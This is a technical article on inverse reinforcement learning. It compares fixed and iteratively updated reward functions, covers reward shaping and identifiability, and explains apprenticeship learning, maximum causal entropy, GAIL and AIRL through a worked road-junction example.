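# Fixed and repeatedly updated reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

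## Inverse reinforcement learning and its two training choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, which gives actions numerical scores, to explain recordings of an expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and produces behaviour that scores highly on it. Most applications of the inverse method also train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on the inferred reward. This training can happen after the reward is final or while it is still changing, and the choice can affect both the policy and the reward.

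### From rewards to behaviour and back

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot car that has to cross a city as quickly as possible. The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s (such as the car's intersection and the traffic around it), actions a (left, right, straight on), transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) and a reward r(s,a). The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. They depend only on the current state and action, not on the route that led there, which is what "Markov" means. In the car example, the reward could be minus the number of minutes it takes to reach the next intersection.

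A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current practice it is usually a neural network. The return of a drive is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that an agent looks ahead about 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Reinforcement learning searches, mostly by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return.

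All of this assumes that somebody has written down the reward. That is often the hard part, and it is slow because a designer has to train an agent on a draft reward to check it. Demonstrating the task can be easier. A taxi driver may be unable to say how many minutes a stop sign is worth but can drive across town. Recordings of such drives, as sequences of states and actions, are expert demonstrations. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) formulates the inverse problem as finding a reward under which the expert's policy has the highest expected return, at least approximately.

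Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations, in which a policy is trained to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Gammelli and colleagues point out that in a city, the cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection but have no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never crossed. A method that instead learns the expert's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can apply it to streets that aren't in the recordings.

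### Two choices and four procedures

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms are loops. Gammelli and colleagues reduce them to two steps, repeated until convergence: update the reward, then adjust the policy to do well on the current reward. This description leaves open two questions that are easy to confuse.

The first choice is whether the reward changes while a policy is training. The second is whether training continues from the current policy or restarts from a random one once the reward has changed or become final. The choices are independent, so someone could revise the reward a hundred times and restart the policy after every revision or not at all. Four procedures cover most of what researchers do.

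| Procedure | Reward during policy training | Where policy training starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reward | Final before any policy training | Normally a random policy |
| Full re-solve | Constant within a round, revised between rounds | A random policy or the previous round's |
| Alternating small steps | Revised after every slight policy update | The current policy |
| Alternating, then freezing and retraining | Revised at first, then frozen | The current policy at first, then a random one |

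In the first procedure, the reward has to come from data that exist before any policy does. Roy describes a 2019 example by Brown and colleagues in which people rank demonstrations from worst to best and a model learns a reward that agrees with the ranking. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quadratically with the number of demonstrations, so even a small set provides a fair number of them (12 demonstrations give 66 pairs). The policy is then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the data contain nothing about the unusual states a new policy may reach.

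The classic example of a full re-solve is apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ might list the speed limit and the number of stop signs. Each policy π then has a feature expectation μ(π), which is its expected discounted total of each feature. In every round, the algorithm finds weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest possible margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below a small threshold ε. Every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and Roy lists this amount of computation as one of the field's two main difficulties. The other is that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

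Alternating between small updates to the policy and the reward reduces the computation needed. Each round improves the policy a little on the current reward, then changes the reward a little in response to the new policy. In the adversarial methods described in Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes expert behaviour from the policy's. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes an early deep-learning version of the loop, which runs until the learned cost (a reward with the sign flipped) has converged and the policy reliably imitates the expert.

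Such a loop produces a reward and a co-trained policy, meaning the policy that trained while the reward was being learned. The co-trained policy learned from a long series of rewards, not just the final one, so its success doesn't show that the final reward could have taught the task alone. The fourth procedure tests this by freezing the final reward, discarding the co-trained policy and training a newly initialised one. This is a hard test because the new policy visits states that the co-trained policy stopped visiting long ago, and the final reward may be poorly fitted there.

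### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore always has at least one useless solution, and it generally has many others.

Some of the freedom is harmless. Doubling all rewards does not change which policy is best, though *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that if the model of the expert includes some randomness, the scale of the noise has to change along with the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward is safe only when something controls the length of an episode. If the car gets −1 for each minute on the road, adding 2 makes every minute earn +1, so the best policy becomes to keep driving and never arrive.

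A deeper ambiguity arises because behaviour reveals only how actions compare. Many methods model the expert as maximising the return plus an entropy bonus, which favours less predictable action choices. Such an expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking that action there. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, these probabilities depend only on differences in Q between actions in the same state. Demonstrations therefore cannot reveal a change to the reward that raises Q by the same amount for every action in a state, however many there are.

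Potential-based shaping is the general form of such a change. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and define a new reward

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The gain from entering a state cancels the loss from leaving it at the next step, so after T steps the total addition to the return is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero in an endless task with bounded potentials, and in a task that ends, the potential of final states is usually set to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same.

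Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, along with a converse: any other kind of addition can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task. For an expert with an entropy bonus, two rewards produce the same policy under given dynamics and discount if and only if they differ by a shaping term, with Φ(s′) averaged over the possible next states. Kang presents this theorem, which goes back to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one exemption, for changes to the reward in places that the optimal policy has no chance of reaching. This exemption may be small in theory, since an expert with an entropy bonus takes every available action now and then, but a finite set of recordings can easily miss most of the city.

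An algorithm has to add an assumption to get a single answer. Margin methods such as apprenticeship learning choose rewards that make the expert score clearly better than the alternatives. Maximum-entropy methods choose the explanation that assumes the least. According to Kang, economists often assume they know the reward of one action in each state, such as replacing the engine in a well-known study of bus maintenance. Given the expert's policy, the dynamics and the discount, the assumed rewards determine all the others, which are correct only if the assumed ones are.

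### Same optimum, different speed

Shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can change how long the car takes to learn it. Suppose the car gets a reward of 1 on arrival, ten blocks away, and 0 everywhere else. A random policy gets no feedback until it reaches the address by chance. If Φ is −0.1 times the number of blocks remaining, and we ignore discounting, each block in the right direction adds 0.1 and each block in the wrong direction subtracts 0.1, so the car learns something from its first move. The shaping rewards for a loop round the block add up to zero. Without the penalty for moving away, an agent could run in circles and collect the bonus without ever reaching the goal, a known result that Roy mentions.

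A potential can also slow training. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that avoiding this takes careful design and knowledge of the task. If the sign of Φ were reversed in the example above, the best policy would stay the same, but the car would be penalized for every block it drove in the right direction until it arrived.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why this happens. For several learning algorithms that store estimates of Q(s,a), shaping the reward with a potential leads to the same updates as leaving the reward unshaped and adding the potential to the initial estimates. Shaping can therefore help or hinder learning, just as initial estimates can. This links the two training choices, because a policy that continues training keeps what it has already learned, while one that restarts has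 only the guidance in the reward. Two learned rewards that are equivalent in theory may therefore seem equally good when the old policy continues, but differ greatly in how well they train a new one.

### Who needs the reward

Someone who wants a policy for the same environment can throw the reward away once training is over. The apprenticeship setting shows why. If the feature expectations of the learned policy are within ε of the expert's, then for any weights w of length at most 1 the two policies' expected returns differ by

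|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ε,

where π_E is the expert's policy. The bound holds for the true weights too, whatever they are, so the policy is nearly as good as the expert even if the algorithm's own weights are badly wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point in reverse: matching features is enough for imitation and does not identify the reward.

Knowing the reward is useful when the learner has a different body or different abilities from the expert, or when the dynamics change, as when roadworks close half the city centre. The expert's turns are then wrong, but a preference for fast roads still makes sense. The reward can also help a learner outperform the expert. A policy that copies a taxi driver will at best drive as well as the driver, whereas a planner with a good reward and a complete map might find routes the driver never thought of.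 Some people want only to interpret the reward, not to train a robot with it. Kang's examples include health economists who study how physicians trade risk against benefit, and marketing analysts who want to predict how shoppers will respond to a new offer.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That is plausible for the true reward, but a learned reward may be the true one plus an arbitrary shaping term, which causes problems for both inspection and transfer. Inspecting the raw numbers can be misleading because two rewards that look nothing alike may be equivalent. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proposes choosing one standard representative from each class of equivalent rewards so that they can be compared meaningfully. The problem is worse for transfer. If the learned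 reward depends only on s and a, its shaping term contains an average of Φ(s′) over the next states of the old environment. When the dynamics change, that average is out of date, so the term no longer cancels along a trajectory and the reward may favour the wrong policy.

### Three scores

Benchmark tasks come with a reward that their designers wrote by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning experiments, researchers hide this ground-truth reward from the learner and use it only to score the resulting policies. The learned reward is unsuitable for scoring because a policy can score highly on it while doing badly at the intended task, a failure known as reward hacking.

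Co-trained performance is the ground-truth return of the co-trained policy in the original environment. Retraining performance is the ground-truth return, in the same environment, of a newly initialised policy trained only on the frozen reward. Transfer performance is the ground-truth return of a policy trained on the frozen reward in an environment with changed dynamics, measured in that changed environment.

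A reward that was fixed before any policy training has no co-trained score, because no policy trained alongside it. For the alternating procedures, the useful comparison is between co-trained and retraining performance. If the co-trained score is high and the retraining score is low, the loop produced a good policy but a reward that could not reproduce it. The reward might favour the wrong behaviour, or it might favour the right behaviour but be shaped in a way that keeps a new policy from learning it in the available training time. Training another new policy on the ground-truth reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, at least shows whether the training budget was large enough for the task.

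## Theory: solving the policy problem fully after each reward update

Solving the policy problem fully is the easiest procedure to analyse because each reward update starts from a policy that is optimal for the current reward. Classical theory shows that this produces a good policy under fairly mild assumptions. Whether it also produces a reward that can train a new policy depends on the entropy bonus and on which of the many rewards the algorithm keeps.

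### Apprenticeship learning returns a mixture

A task with a single choice shows what can go wrong. At a junction, the expert driver takes the main road 80% of the time and a side street 20% of the time, and then the episode ends. The only feature is 1 for the main road and 0 for the side street, so the expert's feature expectation is 0.8, and the feature's weight w is the main road's reward minus the side street's.

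Suppose apprenticeship learning starts with a policy that always takes the side street and has a feature expectation of 0. The weight that puts the expert furthest ahead of this policy is w = 1, with a margin of 0.8. The optimal policy for that reward always takes the main road and has a feature expectation of 1. No weight puts the expert ahead of both policies, because the main-road policy scores higher than the expert when w is positive and the side-street policy does when w is negative. The best choice is then w = 0, with a margin of 0, and the algorithm stops.

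The final reward is zero everywhere, so a new policy trained on it could do anything, and neither of the two existing policies drives like the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore return a mixture, which picks one of the policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members', so choosing the main-road policy 80% of the time matches the expert's exactly.

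A designer who wants a single policy can inspect the candidates and choose one. At least one performs as well as the expert under the true reward, to within the tolerance ε, but the algorithm can't identify which one because the true reward is unknown. With k features, the designer has to inspect at most k + 1 policies.

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that avoids the margin optimisation. It draws a line from the current best mixture to the newest policy in the space of feature expectations, finds the point on the line closest to the expert, and uses the remaining difference as the next reward weights. Both versions stop after at most on the order of

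k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1−γ)ε))

rounds. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, reduced the dependence on the number of features from k ln k to ln k, which for 64 features means roughly 64 times fewer rounds, ignoring constants. Their algorithm lowers the weight of features on which the policy already does well compared with the expert. It also returns a mixture, with equal probability on each round's policy. If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, this mixture can outperform the expert.

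### Maximum causal entropy and its gradient

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes the mixture unnecessary because it selects one policy, the most random of those that match the expert's feature expectations. Brian Ziebart and colleagues published it in 2010, following a simpler maximum-entropy method from 2008.

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The 2008 method suits environments where each action has only one possible outcome. Where outcomes are random, it models the expert as partly able to choose lucky ones, so it predicts too many risky shortcuts.

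Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the algorithm from a constrained optimisation problem. Let H(π) be the policy's causal entropy, meaning the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) over an episode. The problem is to maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E, where μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations. The standard approach replaces the constraint with a price θ for each feature's mismatch:

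Λ(π,θ) = H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ_E).

For a fixed θ, the term θ·μ_E is a constant. The best policy therefore maximises θ·μ(π) + H(π), which is the return under the reward θ·φ(s,a) plus an entropy bonus. In other words, the prices are reward weights. A procedure called soft value iteration computes the best policy by working backwards from the last step:

Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

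π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The dual function g(θ) is the value of Λ at this best policy, and the right weights are the ones that minimise it. For any one policy, Λ is linear in θ. Since g takes the maximum over all policies, it is convex and has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. A small change in θ affects g directly and also through the policy, but the second effect is zero to first order because the policy is already optimal. That leaves

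∇g(θ) = μ(π_θ) − μ_E,

where π_θ is the best policy for θ. A downhill step of size η is therefore

θ ← θ + η(μ_E − μ(π_θ)),

or expert feature counts minus policy feature counts. If the expert spends more time on fast roads than the policy does, the reward for fast roads goes up.

This procedure is called dual ascent, although it decreases g under the sign convention used here. Gleave and Toyer show that the same step is gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the expert's behaviour, so the method is also maximum likelihood estimation. As a maximum likelihood method, it can use a neural network as the reward, with gradients of the reward replacing feature counts, but then the feature-matching justification no longer applies and the problem is no longer guaranteed to be convex.

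The derivation depends on solving the policy problem fully. If policy training stops early, the effect through the policy is no longer zero, so the difference in feature counts is not the exact gradient of g.

### The junction with an entropy bonus

At the junction, the best policy takes the main road with probability 1/(1+e^−θ) when the reward gap is θ. Starting from θ = 0 with step size 1, dual ascent proceeds as follows.

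| Updates so far | Reward gap | Policy takes main road | Expert minus policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 57.4% | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 62.8% | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.697 | 66.8% | 0.132 |
| 16 | 1.328 | 79.0% | 0.010 |
| Limit | ln 4 = 1.386 | 80.0% | 0 |

A fresh policy trained on the final reward gap of ln 4 takes the main road e^(ln 4) = 4 times as often as the alternative, which reproduces the 80/20 split. With an entropy bonus, each reward has exactly one best policy, so if training always runs to completion, the choice between continuing from the old policy and restarting from a random one affects only the training time.

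Retraining a policy on the frozen reward reliably reproduces the expert only if the entropy bonus keeps the weight it had while the reward was being learned. With the gap frozen at 1.386, the new policy takes the main road 94% of the time if the bonus is halved and 67% if it is doubled. Retraining with different settings can therefore fail even when the reward is right for the original ones.

### The junction without an entropy bonus

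Without the bonus, the optimal policy always takes the main road if the gap is positive and never takes it if the gap is negative. The 80/20 policy is optimal only if the gap is exactly zero, and then every other policy is optimal too.

Suppose the same updates start with a gap of 0 and a 50/50 policy. The gap rises to 0.3, and the policy switches to always taking the main road. That is too often, so the gap falls to 0.1 and then to −0.1, where the policy switches to always taking the side street. From then on, the gap repeats the sequence 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1. The policy takes the main road in four rounds out of five, so the average over rounds is exactly 80/20, but no single policy in the cycle has that split. Smaller steps bring the gaps closer to zero, but the policy still jumps between extremes.

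The expert is therefore not optimal under any reward in the cycle. The problem arises because the expert mixes actions. If the driver always took the main road, any positive gap would make that choice optimal, and a fresh policy would learn it.

### Which policy and which reward have a guarantee

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat these algorithms as ways of playing a game. One player chooses a policy π and the other chooses a reward f from a fixed class:

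min_π max_f J(π_E,f) − J(π,f),

where J is the expected return under f. If no reward in the class puts the expert far ahead of the policy, the policy must be nearly as good as the expert under the true reward, provided that the class contains it.

There are two ways to find a solution. In the dual approach, the reward follows a no-regret rule and the policy is a best response, meaning it is optimal for the current reward. A no-regret rule has an average loss that approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and suitably small gradient steps achieve this. Apprenticeship learning and the maximum-entropy methods are dual. In the primal approach, the policy follows the no-regret rule and the discriminator gives the best response by choosing the reward that most clearly separates the current policy from the expert. Swamy and colleagues classify GAIL, an adversarial method, as primal.

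In the dual approach, the average of all the rewards and the average of all the policies together approximately solve the game. When an entropy bonus is added, Swamy and colleagues prove a result that is more useful for retraining. If a fresh policy is optimal for the averaged reward plus the bonus, its return over an episode of T steps is within 2δT of the expert's under every reward in the class. The error δ shrinks with more rounds and a suitably weak bonus. The proof applies to finite state spaces and an unrestricted policy class, and it does not cover the last reward in the sequence.

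The primal guarantee applies to the best iterate, which is the policy in the run with the smallest worst-case gap to the expert. The rewards from a primal run can be useless for retraining. In the junction example, if the difference in reward between the main road and the alternative must stay between −1 and 1, the discriminator sets it to 1 while the policy takes the main road less than 80% of the time and to −1 once the policy goes above 80%. The policy hovers around 80%, but a new policy trained on the last reward without an entropy bonus would either always take the main road or never take it.

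| Method | Last reward | Averaged policy | Best single policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apprenticeship learning | No guarantee | A suitably weighted mixture is close to the expert | At least one is good under the true reward, but the learner can't identify it |
| Maximum causal entropy, run to convergence | An optimal fresh policy matches the expert's features | Not needed | The last policy matches the expert's features |
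| Dual game with entropy bonus | No guarantee, but an optimal fresh policy for the averaged reward is close to the expert | Close to the expert | No separate guarantee |
| Primal game | No guarantee | Close to the expert | Close to the expert under every reward in the class |

The two rows with an entropy bonus are consistent, because if the weights converge, the last reward and the averaged reward approach the same limit. If a run stops early, the two rewards may still differ, and averaging is then the safer choice in theory. In practice, averaging the outputs of reward networks is easy, but a mixture of hundreds of policies is awkward to store and run. Many algorithms instead return the policy with the lowest validation error, which the averaging theorems do not strictly cover.

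### The cost in environment steps

If one reinforcement learning run takes a million environment steps, a hundred reward updates, each followed by training from a random policy, would take 100 million. A physical robot that acts 20 times a second would need about 58 days of uninterrupted operation.

If continuing from the previous policy reduces every solve after the first to 100,000 steps, the total is

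1,000,000 + 99 × 100,000 = 10.9 million,

or about six days. One run that updates the reward every 10,000 steps also makes a hundred updates but takes only a million steps, or 14 hours. The saving comes at a price, because the policy is generally not optimal for the current reward when the next update arrives.

These figures assume that each solve is manageable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that in the worst case, standard primal and dual methods need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with episode length. The difficulty is exploration, because a tree with two actions at each of 30 steps has about a billion routes, and the reward may be at the end of only one.

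Changing the reward can make the policy search start again. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a small tree in which the adversary moves part of the reward to a different leaf after each policy update. Every best response then requires a new search of the whole tree, and successive policies may have little in common. A policy that continues training would start each search committed to a branch that is no longer rewarded.

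### Using the expert's data to search less

Demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, so Swamy and colleagues (2023) start training episodes from those states. One of their algorithms works backwards. It trains a policy for the last step, starting from states at the end of the demonstrations, then moves one step earlier and trains a policy for that step while keeping the later one fixed. In the tree above, the learner then has two choices to compare at each of 30 levels, or 60 choices instead of a billion routes. The number of interactions needed becomes polynomial in the length of the episode.

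The drawback is a weaker error bound. An early mistake can take the learner to states the expert never visited, where it has had little training. The possible loss therefore grows with T², where T is the number of steps, compared with T for standard inverse reinforcement learning. With an average error of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bounds are 1,000 and 1, respectively. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total reward is at most 1,000, so a bound of 1,000 is nearly useless.

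The practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes expert starts, which begin from states in the expert's demonstrations, with ordinary ones. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found strong policies much faster than a standard method on four of five simulated tasks. Using expert starts half the time worked better than always using them on the walking tasks, but always using them worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

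Most simulators can easily start from arbitrary states, but a real robot usually cannot, so Ren and colleagues add expert data to the policy's training data. In each round, their simpler algorithm, HyPE, adjusts the reward slightly, collects new episodes, and trains the policy and its value estimates on a mixture of these episodes and the expert's. It continues from the previous round's policy and value estimates. A second algorithm, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment and starts episodes inside it from states the expert visited.

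On simulated walking tasks, HyPE and HyPER came close to the expert's performance much faster than the alternatives. HyPER had only 150,000 environment steps, compared with a million for the methods without a learned model. On a large maze, the standard interactive methods scored zero. HyPE scored above zero but did worse than behaviour cloning unless it could also start from expert states. HyPER beat behaviour cloning without resetting the real environment.

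In a related approach, *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains the policy in the inner loop on stored data, with an algorithm that assigns low values to unfamiliar behaviour. The policy then collects new episodes, which train the discriminator and expand the stored data.

Such shortcuts can work because the policy only has to compete with the expert, which is easier than finding the optimum. For a run of N rounds, Ren and colleagues bound the averaged policy's shortfall under the true reward by

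(R_π + T·R_f) / N,

where R_π bounds how far the policies fall short of the expert in total, each under its own round's reward, and R_f is the regret of the reward rule. The true reward is one of the options that the reward rule competes with in hindsight, so a policy sequence that keeps up with the expert on the chosen rewards must also nearly keep up on the true one.

Using expert data in the inner loop helps someone who wants a policy but makes the final reward harder to trust. The inner loop may never have searched for behaviour that scores higher than the expert's, so such behaviour may exist undetected. A new policy trained on that reward from ordinary starting states, without expert data, may find it, or may find nothing because the reward alone gives too little guidance.

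### When the learner can't copy the expert

Most of these guarantees assume that the learner could in principle reproduce the expert's behaviour, which a robot with weaker motors or poorer sensors than the demonstrator's cannot do. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier lower bound to show that no algorithm can then guarantee success with a polynomial number of interactions unless the problem has additional structure. The bound holds even if the learner can query the value of taking each action and then letting the expert take over. The obstacle is computation, because an algorithm that compares every pair of candidate policies needs only a moderate amount of expert data, but there are far too many pairs to compare when the policies are neural networks.

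The extra structure they propose is approximate policy completeness. At states the expert visits, there is some best possible improvement over the current policy, using any action at all, and some best improvement that the learner's own policies can achieve. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest difference between the two over all policies and rewards in the classes. With unlimited expert data, their algorithm GUITAR returns policies whose average falls short of the expert by at most

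T·ε_Π + T²·ε + T·√(ln|R| / N),

where ε is the error of the policy solver and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. More training reduces the second term and more reward updates reduce the third. Neither affects the first, because it reflects what the learner is able to do.

Expert states may also be the wrong place to start, because the learner may be unable to reach them. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding starting states from a weaker demonstrator that the learner can imitate can help, if those states cover the ones visited by the best policy available to the learner. In their test maze, a barrier blocked the learner from following the expert's route, and starting from states the learner could reach worked better than starting from the expert's.

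## Theory: alternating small policy and reward steps

An alternating method changes the reward before the policy has fully adapted to the previous change, so the difference in feature counts is no longer the exact gradient. Some researchers use adversarial methods and analyze the point at which neither the policy nor a classifier can improve, but they mostly leave open how training reaches that point. Others keep the maximum-likelihood objective and limit how much the reward or the policy can change in one step.

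### GAIL and the density ratio

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) asked whether someone who only wants a policy needs a reward at all. They considered the slow approach of learning a reward by maximum causal entropy, with a convex penalty on the reward, and then training a policy on it to convergence. They proved that this produces the same policy as minimising a single expression, the distance between the policy's visitation and the expert's, minus the policy's entropy. The penalty determines which distance is used.

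The visitation ρ_π(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. A policy that matches the expert's visitation also matches the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert reaches. At the junction from the previous section, where the expert takes the main road 80% of the time and the episode then ends, each action's visitation equals its probability.

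GAIL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, and which a classifier can estimate from samples. Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's probability that a state–action pair came from the expert. The objective is

min_π max_D E_{π_E}[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the learner's probability, which only swaps the two labels.) Each round collects episodes with the current policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes one policy step with −log(1 − D) as the reward. The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far a policy can move from its predecessor in one update. The next round continues from the same policy and the same discriminator.

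For a fixed policy, the ideal discriminator has a simple form. At a single state–action pair, the objective depends on D through ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D), where ρ_E is the expert's visitation. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), and therefore

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E / ρ_π).

The left side of the second line is the discriminator's logit, the network's output before conversion to a probability. For an ideal discriminator, the logit is the log ratio of expert to policy visitation. GAIL's own reward, −log(1 − D), then equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), so it increases with the same ratio.

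At the junction, the ideal discriminator gives the following values.

| Policy takes main road | D for main road | D for side street | Logit gap (main minus side) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 1.386 |
| 65% | 0.552 | 0.364 | 0.767 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | −0.811 |

The expert is the same in every row, but the reward gap shrinks to zero and then changes sign as the policy changes. The reward indicates which action the current policy should take more often, not how good the main road is. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) call such a reward local for this reason in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

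### Freezing GAIL's reward

Without an entropy bonus, GAIL ideally ends with an 80/20 policy and a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for both actions. The reward is then −log(1/2) = 0.693 for either one. The co-trained policy stays at 80/20, but a new policy learns nothing from the frozen reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give this reason in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for considering GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

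Stopping just before or after the end point can be worse than stopping exactly on it. If the co-trained policy is at 81%, the logit gap is about −0.06, and a new policy trained on that frozen reward without an entropy bonus will always take the side street. The co-trained policy would therefore score very well even though a policy retrained on the same reward would score very badly.

When the policy controls episode length, the constant reward can favour longer or shorter episodes. GAIL's 0.693 per step favours long episodes, while log D would give −0.693 and favour short ones. Only the logit gives zero, which favours neither.

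With an entropy bonus, the final policy is in principle the unique optimum for the final reward plus the bonus, because the two form a saddle point in Ho and Ermon's proof. With λ = 0.001, the junction's end point has a reward gap of about 0.0014, and a new policy trained with the same bonus would return to almost exactly 80/20. But a neural network's errors would probably hide a gap that small. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 on all their tasks except one, a simulated arm called Reacher, where λ = 0.001 slightly improved the results.

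The value of 1/2 also applies only in states that the expert or the policy visits. If a new policy reaches states that neither visited, the ideal discriminator is undefined there (0/0), and a real network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

None of this is a problem for GAIL's intended use. On nine simulated control tasks, its co-trained policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the most complex task, a humanoid, they matched the expert with every amount of data tested. Training needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert on the true reward.

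### AIRL builds the policy into the discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, gets a more lasting reward from almost the same loop. Fu and colleagues give the discriminator the form

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Training adjusts only the function f, a neural network, while the current policy supplies π(a|s). The policy's reward is the logit, which simplifies to

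log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The term −log π(a|s) acts as an entropy bonus of weight 1 on top of the return under f.

At the ideal end point, the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2, as in GAIL. But D = 1/2 now requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), so f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). At the junction, f is log 0.8 = −0.223 for the main road and log 0.2 = −1.609 for the side street. The reward gap is ln 4, as with dual ascent. A new policy trained on f with an entropy bonus of weight 1 therefore takes the main road 80% of the time and the side street 20%, as the expert does.

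The designer should freeze only f, because it is the part of the discriminator that preserves the expert's preference. The full logit, f − log π, is zero for both actions, so it is as useless as GAIL's. When a new policy is trained on f, the entropy bonus has to be computed from the new policy's log probabilities, not the old policy's.

The same holds in tasks with many steps. Take f = log π_E as the reward and suppose that the soft value of every next state is zero. Then the value of the current state is

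V(s) = log Σₐ exp(log π_E(a|s) + γ·0) = log 1 = 0,

so a value of zero everywhere is consistent, and the best policy is exp(log π_E(a|s)), which is the expert's. This calculation doesn't involve the transition probabilities at all. A new policy trained on this reward will therefore copy the expert's turns even after roadworks have closed the road ahead, which is ideal for retraining and bad for transfer.

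The link to the true reward comes from the equations for an expert with an entropy bonus:

log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

AIRL's ideal reward is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the expert's value function. This shaping is very informative because it ranks the available actions without any need to look ahead.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

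For transfer, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network h is meant to absorb the shaping, which leaves g as the reward to transfer. Under three conditions, if training reaches its ideal end point, g provably equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each plus a constant.

The true reward must depend only on the state. The dynamics must be deterministic, because otherwise γh(s′) varies with chance outcomes while log π_E(a|s) doesn't, so f can't exactly equal log π_E(a|s). The dynamics must also be decomposable, meaning that a chain of linked states runs between every two states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

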